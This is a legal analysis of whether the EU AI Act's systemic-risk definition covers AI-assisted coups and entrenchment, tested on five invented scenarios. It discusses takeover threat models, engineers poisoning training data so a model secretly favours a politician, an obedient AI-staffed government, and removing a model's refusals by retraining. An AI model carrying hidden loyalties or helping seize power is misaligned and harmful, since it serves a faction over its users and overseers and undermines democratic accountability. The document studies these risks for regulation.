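The only reported case linking a chatbot to an attempt to suspend a democracy comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President’s Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About ‘Martial Law’*, prosecutors accused Lee Kwang-woo, the head bodyguard in the Presidential Security Service, of asking ChatGPT about "martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly" two hours before the declaration.

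The accusation suggests that Lee knew what was coming, but not that the answers made any difference. A search engine or an encyclopedia could have supplied the same information. The attempt also failed within hours, when some 190 lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted unanimously to lift martial law (Fortune, 2024). Parliament impeached Yoon eleven days after the declaration, according to Fortune's *South Korea’s impeached president refuses to talk to investigators* (2024).

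No documented case appears to show a general-purpose model materially helping a coup attempt or clearly making a government harder to remove. Entrenchment would be hard to document anyway, since a ministry that uses a chatbot to draft a court reform is unlikely to announce it. *InfoOps Bench* draws on real information operations, but it tested whether models would assist with similar operations, not whether any model had done so. A provider can fairly cite the lack of documented cases when it estimates the probability of such outcomes, although the most capable models are very new.

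### Soldiers, institutions and information

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still doubt that they matter, because officers planning a coup need people who will go along with them more than they need information. They went to staff college, they know where the barracks are, and they can read in history books what worked before. A model that improves their plan doesn't solve the problem of finding support. In this respect a coup differs from an attack with a biological weapon, where the attacker may lack expert knowledge.

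Sahoo and Shenk support much of this. They write that "[p]olitical power is not stored in a data centre" and that officials and commanders still have to decide whether to comply. They cite the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, when the government kept channels it could use to contest the plotters' claim that they had already won. In Myanmar in 2021, the army took power through its ordinary chain of command and used its control over communications afterwards. South Korea fits as well, since lawmakers who had physically reached the chamber stopped Yoon with a vote.

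According to Forethought's account, AI might reduce the number of people a plotter needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup requires ten commanders to join, that each has a 70% chance of agreeing, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten agree is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI systems can do the work of five of them, the chance that the other five all agree is about 17%, even though each commander is no more likely to agree than before.

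Real commanders watch one another rather than deciding independently. Studies of coup attempts in Ghana, which Sahoo and Shenk discuss, show officers acting on their expectations about which side will win. This weakens both the arithmetic, which assumes independent decisions, and the sceptic's claim that information is unimportant. If officers join whoever seems to be winning, a faction gains a great deal by controlling what they see during the first few hours. Models that can write convincing orders, fake reports from other garrisons and attack the government's own channels might help it do so. The government can also use AI to expose the fakes, so either side could gain the advantage.

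The reply holds only if an army has already given AI the authority of the five commanders it would replace, and the published evidence doesn't show that any EU country has done this. For a group of officers using commercial chatbots, the sceptic is probably right that today's models remove only a minor obstacle. Entrenchment is different because the rulers already command the soldiers and run the ministries. They need enough people to watch the opposition, process the files and keep the system working, and current models can increasingly do those jobs.

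## The definition applied to five scenarios

Whether Article 3(65) covers an AI-assisted power seizure depends on who attempts it and how they got the model. The five scenarios are invented and share two assumptions. The first is that training the model took 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold in Article 51, and nobody disputes that it is among the most advanced. The second is that a risk counts as specific to high-impact capabilities if the most advanced models make it significantly larger, as the level reading requires.

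### Officers with a public model

In a mid-sized Member State, a colonel and a few fellow officers use ordinary subscriptions to a frontier model to help them stage a coup. The model helps them decide whom to arrest first and, on the night of the coup, break into the defence ministry's phone system.

The scenario easily meets most of the conditions. A coup harms several of the listed interests and disrupts enough trade and banking to affect the Union market, and the model is on sale in the EU. The propagation condition is debatable, but the model's ability to help plotters can pass into other companies' products, just like its ability to help with biological weapons.

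Whether the definition covers this case depends on specificity, and the answer differs for the attack on the phone system and the planning. Developers' own tests show newer models hacking much better than older ones, so the provider almost certainly has to assess the risk of the attack. Nobody has published a comparable test for planning. The planning risk is systemic if the frontier model gives the colonel a much better plan than an older model would, but not if the colonel already learned all of it at staff college. It is somewhat more likely than not that the provider has to assess this risk too. Recital 114 of the AI Act calls for the necessary evaluations before a model first goes on the market, so the provider should have done this work before the colonel subscribed.

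Releasing the model openly would not free the provider from this duty. The colonel could download such a model and retrain it until it stopped refusing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, he would become the new provider, responsible for the altered version, only if he significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which here means about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Its *General FAQ*, from late 2024, puts the cost of training with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros, so the colonel could not afford enough retraining to meet that test on an army salary.

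The original provider therefore stays responsible. One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third test is that a provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. That implies it can foresee the effects of small modifications, and removing a model's refusals is a small and well-known one. The FAQ also warns that people can remove safeguards more easily from open models, so a provider may need to assess and mitigate the risks before releasing one.

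### A government staffed by obedient AI

Forethought imagines a popular president who orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch. The systems must put the president's directives first and run only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the judges allow the deployment. Suppose this happens in a Member State, and the government buys the systems from a contractor that builds on a commercial frontier model.

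The harm to fundamental rights is clear even though the judges have approved every step, because people can no longer count on an official to refuse an unlawful order against them. The Act also covers the model. Article 2(3) exempts a system that the security service uses exclusively for national security, but it doesn't exempt the tax office's system, and the model's provider probably still has to comply with the Act in both cases. The *General FAQ* supports this by stating that the rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for.

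The one exception is a government that retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute. It would probably become the provider, since Article 3(3) allows a public authority to be one. It would then have a legal duty to assess the risk that it was entrenching itself, and would presumably judge that risk acceptable. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

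Specificity is arguable. Obedience isn't an advanced capability, since an old chatbot can be as obedient as a new one, but only a very capable model could do the jobs of the tax inspectors and police commanders a leader would need to replace. Propagation is arguable too. The model's ability to replace officials reaches the ministry through a contractor, which is the route the definition describes, but one government's purchase is hardly "at scale" unless other governments could buy the same thing.

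Whether the definition covers this scenario depends on the market condition. A sensible autocrat wants business to continue as usual, and foreign investors may even welcome the faster permits from the new systems. The economic reading would therefore require evidence of foreseeable damage, such as public contracts that always go to the leader's friends or tax audits that always go against their foreign competitors. Rulers with obedient inspectors do tend to use them this way, but the damage could take years to appear, and a provider could reasonably dispute its size. On the constitutional reading, the loss of independent officials is enough by itself. The definition therefore has a close to even chance of covering this scenario, and any answer deserves low confidence.

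### A hidden loyalty in a popular model

Three engineers at a provider tamper with the training data so that the company's next model secretly favours the leader of a political party. Thousands of companies then build on the model, and their customers include ministries, newspapers and banks.

This scenario fits the definition best. The loyalty spreads down the value chain with every product, so the model's reach helps cause the impact on the Union market, which is not true of the other four scenarios. The model is on sale, and Article 55(1)(b) explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

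The only real doubt is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since experiments have planted loyalties in small models as easily as in larger ones. Hacker and colleagues faced a similar problem with discrimination, where the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. They still concluded that large-scale discrimination is specific to the most advanced models, partly because people use those models for more purposes and trust them more. The same reasoning applies to hidden loyalties. A provider could fairly object that this confuses capabilities with reach, which Article 3(65) treats separately, but recital 110, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, links systemic risk to both. A disloyal frontier model can also do more damage than a disloyal small one. The definition very probably covers this scenario, and this conclusion is the most certain of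 the five.

Coverage is less secure if a contractor, rather than the provider's own staff, plants the hidden loyalty. If a company adapting the model for a ministry uses 10^21 operations of extra training, that is about 17,000 times too little to pass the Commission's one-third test, so the contractor would not normally become a provider with duties under Article 55. The original provider may never see the altered version. But the one-third figure is only indicative of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hidden loyalty could greatly change the risk with very little compute, so the Commission could still treat the contractor as the provider.

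The analysis changes if the disloyal model is part of a very large search engine. According to Hacker and colleagues, recital 118 then presumes that the company has met its AI Act duties by managing risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The DSA covers harm to elections, so it would apply to a search engine whose answers favour one candidate. But a model that acts on its loyalty only when instructed by the person it serves is much less like anything in the DSA.

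### A developer's leaders with an unreleased model

The chief executive of an AI developer and two colleagues keep the company's newest model to themselves. They use it to find compromising material on a Member State's ministers, break into the electoral commission's computer systems and plan a friendly candidate's campaign. Within a year, the three control the government. The company's older models are on sale in the EU, but this one isn't.

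The executives rely on abilities that no public model has, so this scenario easily meets the specificity requirement, which is a problem in the other scenarios. But the Act may not apply to the model at all.

In AGORA's copy of the Act, Article 2(1)(a) binds those who place general-purpose models on the Union market. Under Article 3(9) and (10), a company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on that market, in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union, but Article 2(1)(a) doesn't use that phrase for models. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it goes on the market. The executives' lawyer can therefore argue that the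 company has no duties because it never sold the model.

Kwon and Casper (2026) list this kind of ambiguity among the gaps in recent rules on frontier AI, including the EU's, that could let internal systems escape oversight. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, but still calls it an open question.

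#### Whether the research exception applies

The exception in Article 3(63) probably doesn't protect the executives. Breaking into an electoral commission is not research, development or prototyping, and recital 97 limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. The article itself doesn't include the word "sole", so the lawyer could argue that a model which also helps with research still qualifies. But recitals are meant to clarify vague phrases in the articles, and recital 97 only does that here.

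Article 2(6), one of two other exclusions that mention research, exempts models that someone has developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this using the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates research aimed at products from scientific research, defined as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, Pistillo would exempt small models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them, but not models that a company uses to improve its products. On this reading, a laboratory that builds a secretly loyal model to learn how to detect one would be exempt. The executives would not be, even if their other work counted as scientific research.

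Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Calling the takeover a test would therefore not bring it within the exclusion.

#### Whether the model is on the market

Even if none of the exceptions applies, somebody still has to show that the company placed the model on the market. There are three ways to argue this.

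Pistillo suggests reading "commercial activity" broadly. An EU regulation from 2023 uses nearly the same phrase to cover goods that a trader uses in its own business, so a developer that gives its staff a model might be supplying it commercially. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and nearly erases the difference between that phrase and "putting into service". The reading is even more strained in this scenario, because overthrowing a government is not an ordinary business activity.

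A better argument relies on Recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Pistillo finds this more persuasive because a model can do very little until a company connects it to tools, computers and permissions, and the result is an AI system. A model that hacks an electoral commission would certainly need those connections. However, putting a system into service for one's own use means use "in the Union". If the executives and their computers are all in California, it is unclear whether an attack on a European country would meet that requirement.

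The third argument concerns internal use. Recital 97, which also covers this, lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, however, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under the *General FAQ*'s combined test, a company that has built its own model into its own system is exempt only if the use is purely internal, nobody's rights are affected and the model is not a systemic-risk model. The executives fail the second condition because they are attacking an election, and the third because the model is at the frontier.

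The FAQ's reading of "always" is circular, because a systemic-risk model has to be a general-purpose model first, and whether an unreleased model counts as one is the point in dispute. The recital's sentence could simply mean that systemic-risk models get no exemption once they are on the market, and a recital cannot extend the Act to companies that Article 2(1) leaves out. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission listed internal use that affects people's rights in the Union as an example of placing on the market, but it did not say that all internal use of systemic-risk models counts. That example covers the executives' model and doesn't require the company's computers to be in Europe, but it is only the Commission's interpretation.

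Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that if it left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal systems and ignore the strongest. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that. But Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention internal use, though lawmakers could have included it.

#### What the lifecycle adds

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle, and the duties that go with it, start with pre-training. This appears to contradict Article 3(63), under which a model in development isn't yet a general-purpose model. The *General FAQ* reconciles the two by applying the early duties to models that a company *intends* to put on the market. For instance, the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training finishes.

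If the executives mean to sell the model eventually, the company should therefore be assessing its risks throughout the months when only they can use it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If the executives never mean to sell their model, the lifecycle doesn't create a duty to assess its risks, because it determines how long the duties last, not which models they apply to.

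However, if the executives' private version, perhaps with its safeguards removed, comes from the same pre-training run as a product on sale, the Commission would count it as a version of a model already on the market. Article 55 then applies, and the argument about internal use is unnecessary. The company's duty to assess the plot may therefore depend on whether the executives started from an existing model or paid for a new pre-training run.

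Nobody builds products on a model from a separate run, so its risks also can't spread "at scale across the value chain". Ukrow would presume that the potential to spread exists once the other conditions hold, but evidence can rebut that presumption, and the fact that three people guard the model closely is good evidence against it. The Commission could reply that Article 3(65) refers to general-purpose models in the plural, so this kind of risk only needs to be able to spread through other frontier models. That reading seems strained when the danger comes from abilities that the other models lack.

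The definition therefore probably covers a private version of a public model, but not a wholly private model. Both conclusions deserve only moderate confidence, and the Commission may soon have to take a firmer position. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report on the July break-in at Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If the Commission acts on that incident, it will have to explain why Article 55 applied to a model that OpenAI had not released.

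### A faction outside the Union

A general in a country outside the EU takes power with help from a frontier model that is also on sale in the EU. The Act still applies to the model's American provider, because Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are based.

The result depends on the phrase "at Union level". Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address systemic risks "at Union level" and their sources, whether the risks arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The phrase describes only the risks, and the article doesn't require their sources or the model's use to be in the Union. A provider therefore can't ignore the general just because he uses the model outside the Union.

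The harm itself has to reach the Union. Article 3(65) supports this reading by requiring an impact on the *Union* market, and the Act's purpose under Article 1(1) includes protecting people against harmful effects "in the Union". "At Union level" might also mean that the provider makes one assessment for the whole EU instead of 27 national ones. That reading is compatible with the first and changes nothing here. A stricter reading, under which a risk must affect most or all Member States, is harder to defend, because the definition sets no minimum number of countries.

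Whether a plot meets the definition can therefore depend on where it happens. Suppose the general seizes a small, distant island that hardly trades with Europe. The islanders lose their rights, but the coup has almost no effect on the Union market, so the risk is not systemic. Now suppose the general seizes a neighbour of the EU that supplies a tenth of its gas. Energy prices rise, refugees arrive, and the Union market suffers under any interpretation of the definition. The coup also harms public security inside the EU, which the definition lists, because the Court's concept of public security includes external security and serious disturbance to foreign relations.

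Forethought describes an extreme version in which, if AI development moves very fast, the leading country might dominate all the others, and whoever seized power there could in effect control the rest of the world. It names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one. Such a coup would plainly be a risk at Union level, although the scenario is much more speculative than a gas shortage.

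A provider doesn't know in advance who will use its model to plan a coup, or where, so it has to assess the model rather than a particular coup. A test of whether the model can plan the takeover of an invented country works equally well for a Member State and for an island. In practice, a provider that has assessed the first scenario has already done most of the assessment needed for this one.

The difference may affect the safeguards. A provider could train its model to refuse help with coups in Europe but allow it elsewhere, and Article 55 doesn't seem to forbid that if the coup is on the island. A developer could also leave the EU market altogether. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes that market and another company brings the model in as part of a product, that company is the provider, not the developer.

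### The results side by side

The table assumes that the executives in the fourth scenario use a model from its own pre-training run and never plan to release it.

| Scenario | Protected interest | Specificity | Union market | Propagation | Model within the Act | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with a public model | Met | Met for hacking, arguable for planning | Met | Arguable | Met | Probably |
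| Government staffed by obedient AI | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Met | About even |
| Hidden loyalty in a popular model | Met | Arguable | Met | Met | Met | Very probably |
| Leaders with an unreleased model | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Arguable | Probably not |
| Faction outside the Union | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Met | Depends on the country |

The amount of harm a power seizure does has little influence on these results. The protected interest is in doubt only when the coup happens outside the EU. The other columns vary more, and most of them concern products and markets: whether someone sold the model, who built on it and what happened to trade. This focus is natural because the law grew out of product safety, but it means two takeovers that leave people equally unfree can get opposite answers.

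### Whether the worst fears fit worst

Forethought expects the greatest danger to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The definition covers the first two groups poorly, because project leaders can use a model they never release and a head of state can entrench a government without visibly disturbing the market. It is a much better fit for military officials who use a public model, provided that the model actually helps them.

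The hidden loyalty scenario worries Forethought a great deal and fits the definition best, but only the commercial version fits. In Forethought's worst case, the loyalty begins in models that the company may never release and ends in military systems that Article 2(3) exempts. It may pass through ordinary products on the way, but doesn't have to.

The definition fits this scenario poorly because it is written for risks that spread widely, whereas a model that only three people can use is dangerous because nobody else has anything to match it. Forethought recommends that developers share their best capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. A developer that did so by selling its best model in Europe would reduce this danger and also bring the model under Article 55. It is doubtful that Article 55 applies while the developer keeps the model to itself.

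Forethought's ranking, however, concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when it wrote. With today's models, the scenarios involving the officers and the entrenching government are easier to imagine than the one in which three executives run a state. Developers also want to release their models to earn money from them. If a company releases each model after six months, a two-year plot can't depend on a single secret model, and tests of the released version would show what the executives had been able to do with it. The gap matters most if a company stops releasing its best models.

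Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to delete the market condition from the definition and to stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models. The first change would probably be enough to cover the entrenching government, and the second would remove most of the doubt about the officers' planning and the hidden loyalty. To cover the executives, whose main defence is that they never put the model on the market, lawmakers would also have to mention internal use in the Act. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo quotes, already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models.
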